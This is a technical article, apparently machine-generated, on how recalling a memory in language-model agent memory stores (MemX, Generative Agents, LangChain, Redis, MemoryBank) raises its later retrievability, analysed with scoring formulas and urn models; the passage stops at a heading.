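# How recall changes later recall in the memory systems of language-model agents

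## How a recalled memory can become easier to recall again

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps, calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next and works only from its context window, the limited text it reads when it produces its next output. Agents that work for weeks or months therefore keep a memory store, a searchable set of records of past events and facts saved outside the context window. Recall means selecting one of these records and placing it in the context window.

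In many designs, recalling a memory changes its record. The software resets a clock on the record, adds one to a counter, slows the rate at which the record fades, or saves new text that repeats it. If later searches take that change into account, recall raises the memory's retrievability (how likely a given later query is to recall it), and higher retrievability leads to more recalls, creating positive feedback. Three early systems set the pattern in different ways: Generative Agents refreshes a last-access time, MemoryBank resets a forgetting curve, and MemGPT moves text between the context window and outside storage. In *MEMOIR*, Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026) liken the effect to a finding from psychology that successfully retrieving something makes it easier to retrieve later. They also warn of lock-in, where memories that the agent retrieves often can crowd out useful ones that it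 has rarely retrieved.

When a memory system can return only a fixed amount of text, a memory that gains a place in the results crowds out another. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) explains why agents don't reread their whole history instead, even with context windows of one or two million tokens (word fragments): models lose information from the middle of a long text, and the cost of rereading a history at every turn grows faster than the history does. The amount of returned text can also decide how memory systems compare. In one of the paper's tests, on questions about 81 research papers, a system called Graphiti came first while returning up to 2.6 million characters per query, but fell to the bottom when limited to about 30,000.

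### From query to context window

*MemX* (Sun, 2026) describes one complete cycle in enough detail to follow. MemX is a memory system for a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Each record holds the memory's text, an embedding, a type, tags, other metadata, an importance value, and two counters, each with its own timestamp. One counts how often a person or program opened the record, and the other counts how often a search returned it.

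Suppose the user asks when the next software release should go out. MemX first turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in this case) that a small separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Every stored memory already has its own embedding. The relevance of a memory m to a query q is how closely the two match, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

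$$\cos(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. MemX pulls up the records that lie closest to the question by this measure, runs an ordinary keyword search alongside, and merges the two lists by rank. Only these candidates go on to the next stage, where each gets a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.45\,f_{\text{sem}} + 0.25\,f_{\text{rec}} + 0.05\,f_{\text{freq}} + 0.10\,f_{\text{imp}}$$

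The first factor is the semantic match, which MemX takes from the merged ranking. The second is recency, which halves with every 30 days since a search last returned the record, or since the record's creation if no search has returned it. The third grows with the logarithm of the number of times a search has returned the record, and the fourth is the importance value.

MemX then drops near-duplicates and returns the k records with the highest scores, which is known as the top-k rule. If k is 5, the sixth-best memory has no influence on the answer. MemX can also return nothing if no keyword matches and no embedding is close enough. The returned texts join the user's question in the context window, where the model reads them together. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents with memory in general.

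In the last step, MemX updates the retrieval time of each record it has just returned and raises its retrieval count by one. The count measures how often search has returned a memory. Sun treats it as a sign of how often the memory has been useful in search, but nothing in the cycle checks whether the model used the text. How often a memory is returned can differ greatly from how often it is useful. Sheverev and colleagues point to systems that score near-perfectly on tests of conversational recall but drop to 40–60% when the same facts have to be used in a task such as web navigation.

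### What a recall leaves behind

When a search in MemX returns a record, the system updates the record's retrieval time and raises its retrieval count. A count of recalls is generally called an access count, but MemX uses that name for the number of times a person or program opened the record. Other designs raise the memory strength S, which sets how slowly a memory fades. In others, the agent saves new text that repeats or summarizes what it recalled, a practice called write-back. Write-back leaves the original record unchanged, but the record's content now has two chances of entering the top k, and the newer wording may be closer to the next similar query.

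A trace can affect later recall in two ways: ranking feedback, which raises the memory's score against its competitors, and survival feedback, which delays the memory's deletion. A design can have either without the other. *MemX* describes ranking feedback. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) gives a clear case of survival feedback. In its design, a memory's strength rises with the logarithm of its access count, and a stronger memory moves more slowly through a series of states that ends in "archive" and "forgotten". Survival feedback can make the remaining memories a good deal easier to recall without changing their scores, because memories that aren't recalled drop out and leave fewer rivals for the k places.

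A trace of recall creates no feedback if neither the ranking rule nor the deletion rule reads it. In MemX, opening a record raises its access count, but ranking uses that count only if the record has no retrieval count. Once it has one, further openings do not affect its ranking. Deletion rules can also ignore use. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) lists, among common hard-coded rules, one that expires records older than a set number of days. If age is counted from the day of writing, recalling a record does not delay its deletion. A "last accessed" field in a database is therefore little evidence of feedback until one finds the code that reads it.

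Two papers from August 2026 make the same distinction in different terms. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) contrasts relevance scores that a system computes and discards with scores that it keeps as evidence for later searches. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) holds that a stored score becomes a reward-like signal once it affects which memories the agent selects, trusts or imitates. The model's behaviour changes with the memories it reuses, even though its parameters stay frozen.

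Nothing obliges a designer to make the trace work in the memory's favour. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, leave the stored text alone and change only the state that governs access to it. In their simplest policy, each appearance of a memory in the search results adds one to a counter n, and ranking multiplies the memory's score by

$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{n}{n+\kappa}$$

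where λ sets the largest possible penalty and κ is the number of appearances that produces half of it. Frequently found memories sink. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, this penalty raised answer scores for all five memory systems in the test, by 0.38 to 2.87 points. On GroupMem, which covers group memory spread over several channels, it lowered accuracy for three of the five. These are small differences, mostly point estimates without error bars, but the mixed signs are informative. A memory that turns up all the time may be a general-purpose nuisance that blocks better evidence, or it may be the one the agent keeps needing, and the count is the same in both cases. The design has another feature worth noticing. The counter follows the host system's original list of results, before the penalty reorders it, so a memory that has sunk goes on collecting counts as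 before. The penalty depends on past retrieval but does not feed on its own effects.

### Recall gain

Designs can be compared by their recall gain, which is how much one recall changes a memory's later score or lifetime, compared with an identical memory that the agent did not recall. The gain is a difference in score for ranking and a difference in lifetime for deletion.

The effect of a past recall on ranking can be measured in units of relevance. If relevance has weight w in the score and a recall adds b, the recalled memory can be up to b/w less relevant than a rival and still rank higher. A bonus of 0.1 therefore offsets a relevance deficit of 0.1 when relevance has a weight of 1, and a deficit of 0.5 when the weight is 0.2.

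MemX gives a worked example. A 30-day-old record that no search has returned and no person has opened has a recency factor of 0.5. Recalling it resets the factor to 1, which adds 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to its score, and raising its recall count from zero to one adds about 0.0035. The total increase is enough to offset a semantic factor that is about 0.29 lower (0.1285/0.45). Nearly all of this advantage comes from the recency reset, and it shrinks with time. Compared with an identical record that was not recalled, the advantage is about 0.24 after a week and 0.15 after a month.

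Some designs multiply relevance by a weight instead of adding the two. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, the score is the cosine similarity times a weight between 0 and 1. With such a formula, a recall that raised a memory's weight from 0.9 to 1.0 would let it outrank another memory still at 0.9 whose similarity was up to 11% higher. Because the boost is proportional to relevance, it helps a close match more than a distant one.

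For deletion the measure is a factor: the life remaining to a memory after a recall, divided by the life it would have had left without one. The common forgetting-curve formula makes retention decay as

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

with t the time on the memory's clock, and the system removes the memory when R falls below a threshold θ. Its full life is therefore S ln(1/θ). With a strength of 5 days and a threshold of 0.05 that comes to 15 days. Now let the agent recall the memory on day 5, when 10 days remain. If the recall raises the strength to 6 and leaves the clock running, 13 days remain, a factor of 1.3. If it resets the clock and leaves the strength at 5, 15 days remain, a factor of 1.5. If it does both, 18 remain, a factor of 1.8. The same double effect on day 14, one day before deletion, multiplies the remaining life by about 18. Clock resets do most for memories that were about to go.

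If each recall resets the decay clock, a memory stays in the store as long as no gap between recalls exceeds S ln(1/θ). If each recall also raises S, the permitted gap widens, so the memory can be kept with less frequent recall. How fast the gap widens depends on saturation, a ceiling or shrinking increment that limits how much repeated recall can add. In the *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* formula (with natural logarithms), the first access adds 0.69 to the logarithmic term and the tenth adds 0.095.

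### A boost of 0.05 against a gap of 0.03

Ranking feedback occurs even in a very small store. Suppose an assistant has three memories about its user and recalls two per request (k = 2). Recalling a memory adds 0.05 to its score, and the bonus lasts until a search does not return that memory. Relevance has a weight of 1. The user first asks the assistant to book a quiet place for dinner, then to order a curry.

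| Memory | Relevance to the dinner request | Relevance to the curry request | Score for the curry request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats no meat | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Dislikes noisy restaurants | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Is allergic to peanuts | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The dinner request correctly recalls the first two memories, and both receive the bonus. For the curry order, the allergy is more relevant than the dislike of noise by 0.03, so it would take second place on relevance alone. The bonus of 0.05 reverses the order, and the model orders a curry after receiving the memory about noise instead of the one about the peanut allergy. Because the noise memory has been recalled again, it keeps its bonus, and the same thing happens with later curry orders.

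The allergy memory is recalled only when its score for a request exceeds the noise memory's by more than 0.05. If the user asks for satay, the allergy memory scores 0.75 and the noise memory 0.68, or 0.73 with its bonus. The allergy memory therefore enters the context window and receives a bonus of its own. From then on it is also recalled for curry orders, where it scores 0.81 against 0.73. A fixed bonus doesn't give either memory a permanent advantage. It keeps the most recently recalled memory ahead only when the two scores, before any bonus, are within 0.05 of each other.

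If the bonuses add up, the noise memory has a bonus of 0.10 after the dinner and one curry. This exceeds the satay request's gap of 0.07, so that request no longer displaces the memory. Each further recall widens the margin. The long-run result depends on how the bonus grows with the number of recalls, and probability theorists have studied a closely related question for decades.

### Repeated reinforcement

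Imagine N memories that are all equally relevant, and an agent that recalls one at a time. Memory i has a count n_i of past recalls, starting from one so that each has some chance, and the probability that it comes up next is

$$P(i) = \frac{n_i^{\,g}}{n_1^{\,g} + n_2^{\,g} + \dots + n_N^{\,g}}$$

The reinforcement exponent g sets how strongly past recalls affect the chance of another recall. Mathematicians model this kind of reinforcement with balls that fall into bins, where each new ball is more likely to land in a fuller bin. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher analysed this model in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, motivated by competition between technologies such as the VHS and Beta video formats, and showed that its behaviour changes abruptly at g = 1.

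Suppose two memories have been recalled 100 and 25 times, so the first has had 80% of the recalls. With g = 0.5, the first memory's chance of being recalled next is 10/(10 + 5), or 67%. That is less than its current share, so its share tends to fall. With g = 1, the chance is exactly 80%, so its share tends to stay the same. With g = 2, the chance is 10,000/10,625, or 94%, so its share tends to rise.

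So for g below 1 the shares even out, whatever the starting point. At g = 1 they settle, but at values that chance decides. If two memories start with a count of one each, every possible division of the recalls is equally likely in the end: a 50–50 split has no better odds than a 99–1 split, and whichever comes about tends to last. For g above 1, one memory takes over. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback*, puts the known result in its strongest form: after some finite time a single bin receives every ball that follows. It can happen at once. Drinea and colleagues give the probability that one particular bin of the two gets all the balls from the very start as

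$$\prod_{x=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+x^{g}}\right)$$

which is zero at g = 1 and about 0.27 at g = 2. Either bin can be the lucky one, so at g = 2 there is a 54% chance that whichever memory comes up first is the only one the agent ever recalls.

A finite time can still be very long. Drinea and colleagues calculate that with g = 1.1, the chance that one bin holds more than 80% of the balls is still below 80% after a million balls. With g = 2, one bin has five or fewer balls after a thousand in 86% of cases, though much of this comes from the tiny starting counts, where two against one is already a large lead. If both bins start with 1,000 balls, one bin still seems slow to dominate after a million balls, even with g = 2. Drinea and colleagues also estimate how many balls the losing bin will ever get. Treating the counts as smooth quantities x and y gives dy/dx = (y/x)^g. For g = 2 and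 starting counts of 100 and 200, the smaller count levels off near 200, and exact calculation gives an average of 201. The trailing memory therefore gets about a hundred more recalls and then practically none.

When g is between 0 and 1, each recall makes that memory's next recall more likely than it was, but by too little to keep a lead growing. Drinea and colleagues call the case of g below 1 "negative feedback" because a lead shrinks, but in this range the effect is positive feedback in the sense that matters for a memory store.

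Nor does g below 1 mean that feedback is harmless once memories differ in relevance. Suppose memory i would come up in proportion to some base rate f_i if counts played no part, and let its chance be proportional to f_i n_i^g. The shares stop moving when n_i is proportional to f_i n_i^g, that is, when

$$n_i \propto f_i^{\,1/(1-g)}$$

At g = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a memory needed for twice as many queries as another ends up being recalled four times as often. At g = 0.9, the exponent is 10, and the same memory ends up being recalled about a thousand times as often.

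### Where agents depart from the model

Real agents add or multiply scores and keep the top k memories, rather than drawing memories in proportion to a count. Any randomness comes mostly from the queries. If the same query kept repeating forever, the exponent would hardly matter, because any bonus, however saturated, would keep the current top k in place, as in the curry orders example.

Variation between queries works against lock-in, though. Suppose two memories are equally relevant on average, but the difference in their relevance varies from query to query along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If whichever memory was recalled last gets a fixed bonus of 0.05, it is recalled again on the next query 84% of the time instead of half. This produces streaks averaging about six queries, but over a long period each memory still gets half the recalls. If the bonus instead grows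 by 0.05 for every recall by which one memory leads the other, a lead of four puts the other memory four standard deviations behind, and it is then recalled for about three queries in 100,000.

Logarithmic bonuses fall between these cases, and their effect can also be expressed as an exponent. Let the score be relevance plus c ln n, with k = 1, and let each memory's relevance vary independently between queries along a Gumbel curve, a lopsided relative of the bell curve, with scale s. The probability of recall is then proportional to n^(c/s), a standard result for such choices, so g = c/s. The exponent therefore depends on the weight given to past use relative to the spread of relevance, and the same software can have an exponent below 1 for a varied stream of queries and above 1, where a single winner is favoured, for a monotonous one. In MemX the count term, converted into units of the semantic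 factor, has c of about 0.011. By itself it would favour a single winner only among near-ties, memories whose match to the queries varies by a standard deviation of less than about 0.014. The recency term is far stronger, but it doesn't accumulate, because each recall only refreshes it and it then fades.

In the urn model, even a memory with a small count keeps a small chance of being recalled. Under top-k retrieval, a memory ranked just below the cutoff has no chance until the query changes, so it cannot gain a trace. Two 2026 works give such memories a way to be retrieved. Anand and colleagues add a bonus for memories that the agent has seldom retrieved. In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) simulated an agent that picks memories at random, favouring those with higher scores, and saw no collapse onto a few memories in the settings he tried. That score is a success rate, which falls when tasks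 fail, so the simulation is weak evidence about counters that can only go up. The extreme case of a takeover under top-k is a fixed group of k memories, because each search must return k different records. Sidorova studies a version of the urn model with several balls per step, but they fall independently and may all land in one bin.

That group will usually be limited to one topic. In MemX, vector or keyword search must retrieve a record before its recency and frequency matter, and neither search depends on past use. If the search leaves out a frequently recalled note about restaurants when the question is about a database, the note's past recalls don't help it. Hu and colleagues' layer has the same limit because it can only reorder the candidates the host system supplies.

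New memories also keep arriving. *Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem* (Chung, Handjani and Jungreis, 2003) adds this to the model by letting each new ball open a new bin with some fixed probability. When g is above 1, almost every ball still either goes into one dominant bin or opens a new one. When g is 1, bin sizes follow a power law, with a few very large bins and many small ones. When g is below 1, large bins are exponentially rare, though the proof assumes that certain limits exist. Unlike a new bin, which starts with a single ball, a new memory may start with a high recency score. MemX dates an unretrieved record from its creation, so a memory written a minute ago has the same recency score as one recalled a minute ago.

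## Resetting the recency clock: Generative Agents and time-weighted retrieval

The simplest trace a recall can leave is a new timestamp. The software records when it last recalled each memory and gives higher scores to those recalled more recently. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used this method in a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. The characters cook breakfast, go to work, gossip about an election and organise a Valentine's Day party. Each character has a memory stream, which is a list of everything it has perceived. Every entry contains a short description in English, the time it was created and the time it was last accessed.

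### The score in Generative Agents

When a character has to act, the software scores every memory in its stream:

$$\text{score} = \widetilde{\text{recency}} + \widetilde{\text{importance}} + \widetilde{\text{relevance}}$$

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding and that of the current situation. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the memory enters the stream: 1 for something as mundane as brushing teeth, 10 for a break-up. Recall has no effect on it. Recency is

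$$\text{recency} = 0.995^{\,h}$$

where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. The tildes mean that each component first goes through min-max scaling, which stretches its values to fill the range from 0 to 1. All three weights are 1. The model then receives as many of the top-scoring memories as fit into its context window, so the number of places depends on how long the texts are.

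At a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, recency takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 ≈ 138 hours to halve, a little under six days. Park and colleagues let the characters interact freely for two game days, during which the unscaled recency of a memory that is never recalled drops only from 1 to 0.79. Based on the decay factor alone, a recall should make very little difference in such a run.

### What min-max scaling does to a recall

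Min-max scaling replaces each value x by its position between the lowest and highest values among the memories being scored:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The least recently accessed memory in the stream therefore gets a scaled recency of 0 and the most recently accessed gets 1, however small the original difference between them. If the software recalls the least recently accessed memory, its scaled recency rises to 1. Its total score is then one point higher, out of a possible three, than that of an identical memory that was not recalled.

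The decay factor has no influence on this maximum. It only decides where the memories in between fall. Take a stream in which the stalest memory has gone 48 hours without a recall and the freshest is brand new:

| Decay factor per hour | Unscaled recency after 48 hours | Scaled, just recalled | Scaled, 12 hours idle | Scaled, 24 hours idle | Scaled, 48 hours idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
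| 0.995 | 0.786 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0 |

Slowing the decay would not weaken the feedback, because the scaling stretches even small recency differences to a full point. With a decay factor of 0.9999 and a stalest memory two days old, the unscaled values differ by only half a percent before scaling. The scaling matters most in short simulations. At 0.995, it multiplies recency differences by 8.8 when the stalest memory is one day old and by 4.7 when it is two days old. After six weeks the multiplier is practically 1, since the stalest memory's unscaled recency is by then close to zero.

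If the software recalls a memory that has been idle for 24 hours in the two-day-old stream, the memory's score rises by 0.53, which puts it that far ahead of an otherwise identical memory that was not recalled. If the software then recalls neither of these memories, nor the one that has been idle longest, the advantage falls to 0.33 after a day and 0.07 after a week.

How much relevance such a gain offsets depends on the query, because relevance is stretched in the same way. If the cosines for one query run from 0.15 to 0.75, a gain of 0.53 makes up for a cosine deficit of 0.32. If they run from 0.30 to 0.50, it makes up for only 0.11. The largest possible gain always equals the full difference in relevance between the least and most relevant memories in the stream. At equal importance, the stalest memory can therefore never outrank one recalled a moment ago. It can only tie, and only if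 it is the most relevant memory in the stream and the other is the least relevant.

A high importance score only partly protects a memory from being outranked by recently recalled ones. The model rates asking a crush out on a date 8 and cleaning up a room 2. In a stream whose ratings cover the full range from 1 to 10, this gap is 0.67 points after scaling, which is less than a memory gains from a full recency reset. A memory of the date that had not been recalled for a long time would therefore rank below an equally relevant, freshly recalled memory of the cleaning.

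### Only the last recall counts

The timestamp holds only one date, so a memory recalled a hundred times gets the same recency as one recalled once, if both were last recalled at the same moment. As with the recency term in MemX, the bonus cannot accumulate, so the design avoids the runaway behaviour of the urn models with a high exponent.

Frequent recall still pays, because it leaves the clock less time to run. Suppose recalls of a memory come at random moments, at an average rate of r per hour, and write λ for the decay constant, −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005. The memory's unscaled recency, averaged over time, is then

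$$\frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

That gives 0.23 for one recall every four weeks, 0.54 for one a week, 0.89 for one a day and 0.995 for one an hour. So the access clock does give higher scores to memories recalled more often, but the gain shrinks as recalls become more frequent. Going from every four weeks to every week adds 0.31, while going from every day to every hour adds 0.10.

New observations weaken the effect further. As in MemX, a new observation starts with the same recency score as a memory that the software has just recalled, so recall gives a memory an advantage over old, neglected entries but not over the newest ones. Figures from Park and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many new observations a character makes. A character writes reflections (general conclusions drawn from its memories) whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two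 or three times a day. If the average event scores 3, the character takes in about 100 to 150 events a day, so one day after a memory is recalled, about that many entries have higher recency scores.

Sheverev and colleagues describe the recency term only as an exponential decay. The decay can run over hours, as Park and colleagues describe it, or over places in a list sorted by last access. Anyone who reuses code for this score should check which it uses. With a factor of 0.995 per place, a memory's unscaled recency halves after 138 newer entries. At 100 to 150 events a day, a recalled memory would lose half its recency in about a day, instead of the six days it would take with the same factor per hour. The sorting direction matters even more, because recalling a memory would lower its score if the list were sorted the wrong way round.

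It is hard to tell from the original experiments whether the refresh helps the characters. Park and colleagues compared the full system with versions that had limited access to memory, reflection and planning, and found that each component mattered for believable behaviour. These comparisons don't isolate the refresh, which would require two versions that differ only in whether recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval or from its creation. The most common errors included failures to retrieve relevant memories. An overly strong recency term would cause such failures, but so could many other things.

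### LangChain: the same clock without the scaling

The idea spread quickly. Stanford's *Assignment 1*, for a course on AI agents and simulations, has students write a function that computes recency from a memory's last access time. LangChain, a programming library for language-model applications, turned the idea into a ready-made component within weeks of the paper's appearance. LangChain's *Time Weighted VectorStore Retriever*, in its first version of April 2023, computes

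$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} + (1 - \delta)^{\,h}$$

where h is the number of hours since the last access and δ is the decay rate. The documentation points out that frequently accessed objects stay "fresh" as a result. The original default for δ is 0.01, so recency halves every 69 hours, twice as fast as in Generative Agents. The retriever returns four memories by default and sets the last-access time of each to the present.

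LangChain's formula does not use min-max scaling. Similarity scores lie between 0 and 1 but often cover only a small part of that range for a given query, while recency falls from 1 toward 0 as a memory sits idle. Resetting a memory's clock adds 0.21 to its score after one idle day, 0.52 after three and 0.82 after a week. If the similarities for a query run from 0.6 to 0.8, a memory at the top of that range that has been idle for 23 hours ranks below one at the bottom that the retriever has just returned. A reset in LangChain's formula can be several times as large as the spread of relevance, whereas in Generative Agents it can at most equal that spread.

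LangChain's documentation illustrates the effect with a store of two texts. "Hello world" was last accessed a day ago and "hello foo" is new. With a decay rate of 0.999, a search for "hello world" limited to one result returns "hello foo", because the exact match has lost its recency score. The documentation presents this as an extreme setting, but a new text can also outrank the exact match at the default rate. After a day at that rate, the exact match scores about 1.79 (1 for similarity, 0.79 for recency), so any new text with a similarity above 0.79 ranks higher. Retrieval then resets the new text's timestamp while the exact match continues to age, so the same search is less likely to find the exact match next time.

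Both ends of the decay scale switch the feedback off. At a rate of 0 every memory has a recency of 1. At a rate of 1 recency is 0 for all of them, which makes the component equivalent to an ordinary similarity search, as LangChain's *Time-weighted vector store retriever* explains in its later documentation. In between, the advantage that a recall still confers t hours later, on a memory that had been idle for h hours, is

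$$(1-\delta)^{t} - (1-\delta)^{t+h}$$

If a memory is recalled after being idle for a week, the default rate gives it an advantage of 0.64 one day later. No other rate could raise that advantage above 0.65, so the default nearly maximizes the recall's effect on the next day's ranking.

In the code, the retriever scores a memory only if it is among the 100 most similar in the store or the last four added. In a large store, past recalls therefore help a memory only on queries about the same topic, as in MemX, but the last four additions are scored whatever their topic. If one of these four falls outside the 100 most similar, it receives no similarity score but still totals almost 1 on recency alone, slightly more than a memory with a similarity of 0.8 that has been idle for a week (0.98). It remains eligible regardless of topic until four newer memories have been added.

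Importance does little to counter this. LangChain's implementation of generative agents divides the model's rating by 10 and multiplies it by 0.15. According to a comment in the code, this makes importance count for less than similarity and time. A bug also makes the code read only the first character of the rating, so a 10 counts as a 1. The highest effective rating is therefore 9, which adds 0.12 points more than a 1. A memory loses as much in recency after 13 hours without a recall.

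Feedback in LangChain is strongest for a query that hardly ever changes. Each agent in the 2023 demonstration has a short description of its own character, which the model writes from memories retrieved by searching for the agent's name followed by "core characteristics". The code updates the description once an hour while the agent is active. An hour after the first search, the memories behind the description still have a recency of 0.99. A memory that has not been retrieved for two days has a recency of 0.62, so its similarity must be about 0.37 higher to replace one of them. New observations can get in easily, but an old fact that the first search missed will probably stay out. The agent's description of itself could therefore settle on an early and partly accidental selection of memories.

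These are hours of real time, since the code reads the computer's clock. If a simulation covers several days of story in ten minutes, every recency value stays between 0.998 and 1, and the feedback almost disappears. Generative Agents avoids this problem by counting game hours. A quick demonstration of an assistant can therefore show almost none of the feedback, even if the same formula has a strong effect when the assistant runs for months.

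### A clock for coding agents

*Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a workshop paper from Argonne National Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Houston, adapts the Generative Agents score to agents that repair software. Such an agent accumulates instructions, views of source code, outputs from its tools and notes of its own. When space runs short, a selector decides which of these objects to show in full. It replaces the others with pointers, short references through which the agent can get the text back. The score is

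$$0.5\,\widetilde{\text{recency}} + 3\,\widetilde{\text{relevance}} + 2\,\widetilde{\text{importance}}$$

with recency falling by 1% per agent step and min-max scaling as before. If all candidates have the same value on a component, each gets 0.5, a case in which the scaling formula would otherwise divide zero by zero. A full reset is now worth half a point out of 5.5, or one sixth of the spread of relevance, compared with the entire spread when all three weights are 1. The paper presents its score as an adaptation of the original and not as a replication.

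An object's clock starts when the object is created and resets when the selector admits it. Automatic inclusion in the context window does not reset the clock. This rule came from experience with an older clock in the same software, which counted every inclusion as an access, even the inclusion of a pointer. Since the program includes most objects at every step, nearly everything looked as if the agent had just used it. A rule that drops the least recently used objects can then end up dropping the oldest ones, because last-access times no longer tell them apart. The positive feedback also disappears, because every object gets the same recency bonus. In the 15 calibration tasks, the two rules for dropping objects gave similar averages of 1.83 and 1.93 repeated tool calls. On eight other tasks the averages were 2.38 and 1.00, with two tasks responsible for the difference, so last-access times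 evidently still distinguished some objects.

The newer clock has a feedback loop. Admitting an object raises its recency, which makes it more likely to be admitted at the next step, even if the agent did not use the text. The researchers also built a demand-based selector, which ranks objects by when the agent last read, retrieved or updated them. The selector's own choices therefore do not reset the clock.

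The main experiment gave six versions of the agent the same tasks, repairs to the mathematics library SymPy, with a limit of 25 steps per run. One version kept its full context, and the other five worked under a common cap for each task. The measure was the number of repeated tool calls, those with exactly the same tool and arguments as an earlier call. A forgetful agent would presumably make more of these, although rerunning a test after an edit also counts as a repeat. Of 24 tasks, 13 stopped because the texts would not fit under the cap by the paper's packing rule, and three because one of the compression methods ran out of options, leaving eight that all six versions finished.

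| Version | Repeated calls, eight tasks | Of these, on task 16281 | Extra model calls | Median run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, no cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 131.7 |
| Newest objects first | 9 | 3 | 0 | 103.0 |
| Most recently demanded first | 7 | 7 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Adapted Generative Agents score | 6 | 0 | 285 | 143.9 |
| Uniform compression | 5 | 2 | 0 | 102.0 |
| Compression by type of object | 2 | 0 | 169 | 154.4 |

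Comparing the second and fourth rows comes closest to comparing clocks, because ranking the newest objects first amounts to using a pure creation clock and both versions pack their objects in the same way. The adapted score averaged 0.375 fewer repeated calls per task than newest-first ranking, with a 95% interval from 1.25 fewer to 0.375 more. All of that difference comes from one task. On the other seven, these two versions made six repeated calls each, and the version that ranks by demand made none. Each version ran only once per task, so a second run could easily change the ranking.

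The paper warns against reading the experiment as a test of the scoring rule. Recency carried little weight in the score, and the two versions also differed in relevance, importance and the amount of text delivered, which varied by up to 18.7% on individual tasks despite the common cap. The researchers also had no valid check of whether the agents repaired the software. The evidence on overhead is clearer. Rating importance took 285 additional model calls over the eight tasks. Runs with the adapted score took longer than those with the newest-first rule on every task, by 67 seconds on average, though part of that difference may come from the different paths the agents took.

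### Creation time, access time or both

Many designs avoid the loop by counting age from when a memory was written. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, from a library for simulations with language-model agents, cites Generative Agents as its inspiration and scales recency and importance in the same way. But it computes a memory's age from the step recorded in the entry, and retrieval does not change that step. The library has not yet added its planned ranking by relevance, so the same memories currently rank highest whatever the situation.

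The choice of clock matters a good deal when facts change. Sheverev and colleagues describe an agent that learned months ago that a user lives in Berlin, but the user has since moved to Lisbon. Suppose the agent recorded the move three days ago, and an hour ago a question about a Berlin landlord retrieved the old record but not the new one. LangChain's formula gives the Berlin record a recency of 0.99 and the Lisbon record 0.48. If only one can be retrieved, the Lisbon record's similarity to the query must be about 0.5 higher for it to be chosen. If recency were measured from creation at the same decay rate, the Berlin record's recency would be practically zero, and the Lisbon record would lead by 0.48.

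Measuring recency from last access works better for old facts that are still true. If recency is measured from creation, a peanut allergy noted a year ago scores effectively zero, even if the agent needs it every week. LangChain measures from last access, so weekly recall keeps the score between 0.18 and 1. Scoring by access time assumes that the agent will need again what it needed lately, whereas scoring by creation time assumes that newer information is more likely to be correct. A store that holds both lasting and outdated facts needs both timestamps.

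Redis' *Recency Boost*, the documentation of a ranking method for agent memory from the database company Redis, combines the two:

$$\text{score} = 0.8\,\text{similarity} + 0.2\,(0.6\,F + 0.4\,N)$$

F, for freshness, halves every 30 days from the memory's creation. N, which Redis somewhat confusingly calls novelty, halves every seven days from the memory's last access. Appearing in search results resets N. Under these default settings, a reset adds at most 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the score, which offsets a similarity deficit of 0.1. After a week without access, it adds half that. Other settings give the access clock more influence. In the configuration Redis suggests for news, a reset can offset a deficit of 0.3.

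Redis illustrates the method with three memories about a user's taste in food. If a memory that nobody has accessed counts from its creation, the defaults give them the following recency contributions:

| Memory | Created | Last accessed | Contribution now | Contribution after one more recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to try Mediterranean food | 2 days ago | today | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Likes Thai food | 7 days ago | 3 days ago | 0.162 | 0.182 |
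| Prefers Italian food | 30 days ago | never | 0.064 | 0.140 |

A single recall more than doubles the Italian memory's contribution, but it remains below the Thai memory's, even if the agent doesn't recall the Thai memory again today. Because of the creation clock, no number of recalls can raise a 30-day-old memory's contribution above 0.14, and that limit keeps falling as the memory ages.

According to the Redis documentation, frequently accessed memories build "momentum", but the formula uses only the date of the last access, so frequent access just keeps the time since that date short. Redis also limits updates to one per memory per hour. This reduces the database's work but does little to limit the feedback, since N falls by only 0.4% in an hour. Redis's best practices also advise developers to access important memories deliberately to raise their scores.

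## Resetting the forgetting curve: MemoryBank

A last-access time reflects only the most recent recall. MemoryBank also stores a memory strength that rises with every recall and never falls, so earlier recalls still count after later ones reset the last-access time. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *MemoryBank* and use it in SiliconFriend, a companion chatbot. The memory store holds dated conversation turns, along with a language model's summaries of each day's events and its portrait of the user's personality. Zhong and colleagues think a companion seems more natural if it forgets old, less important things that have rarely come up since.

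### The update rule

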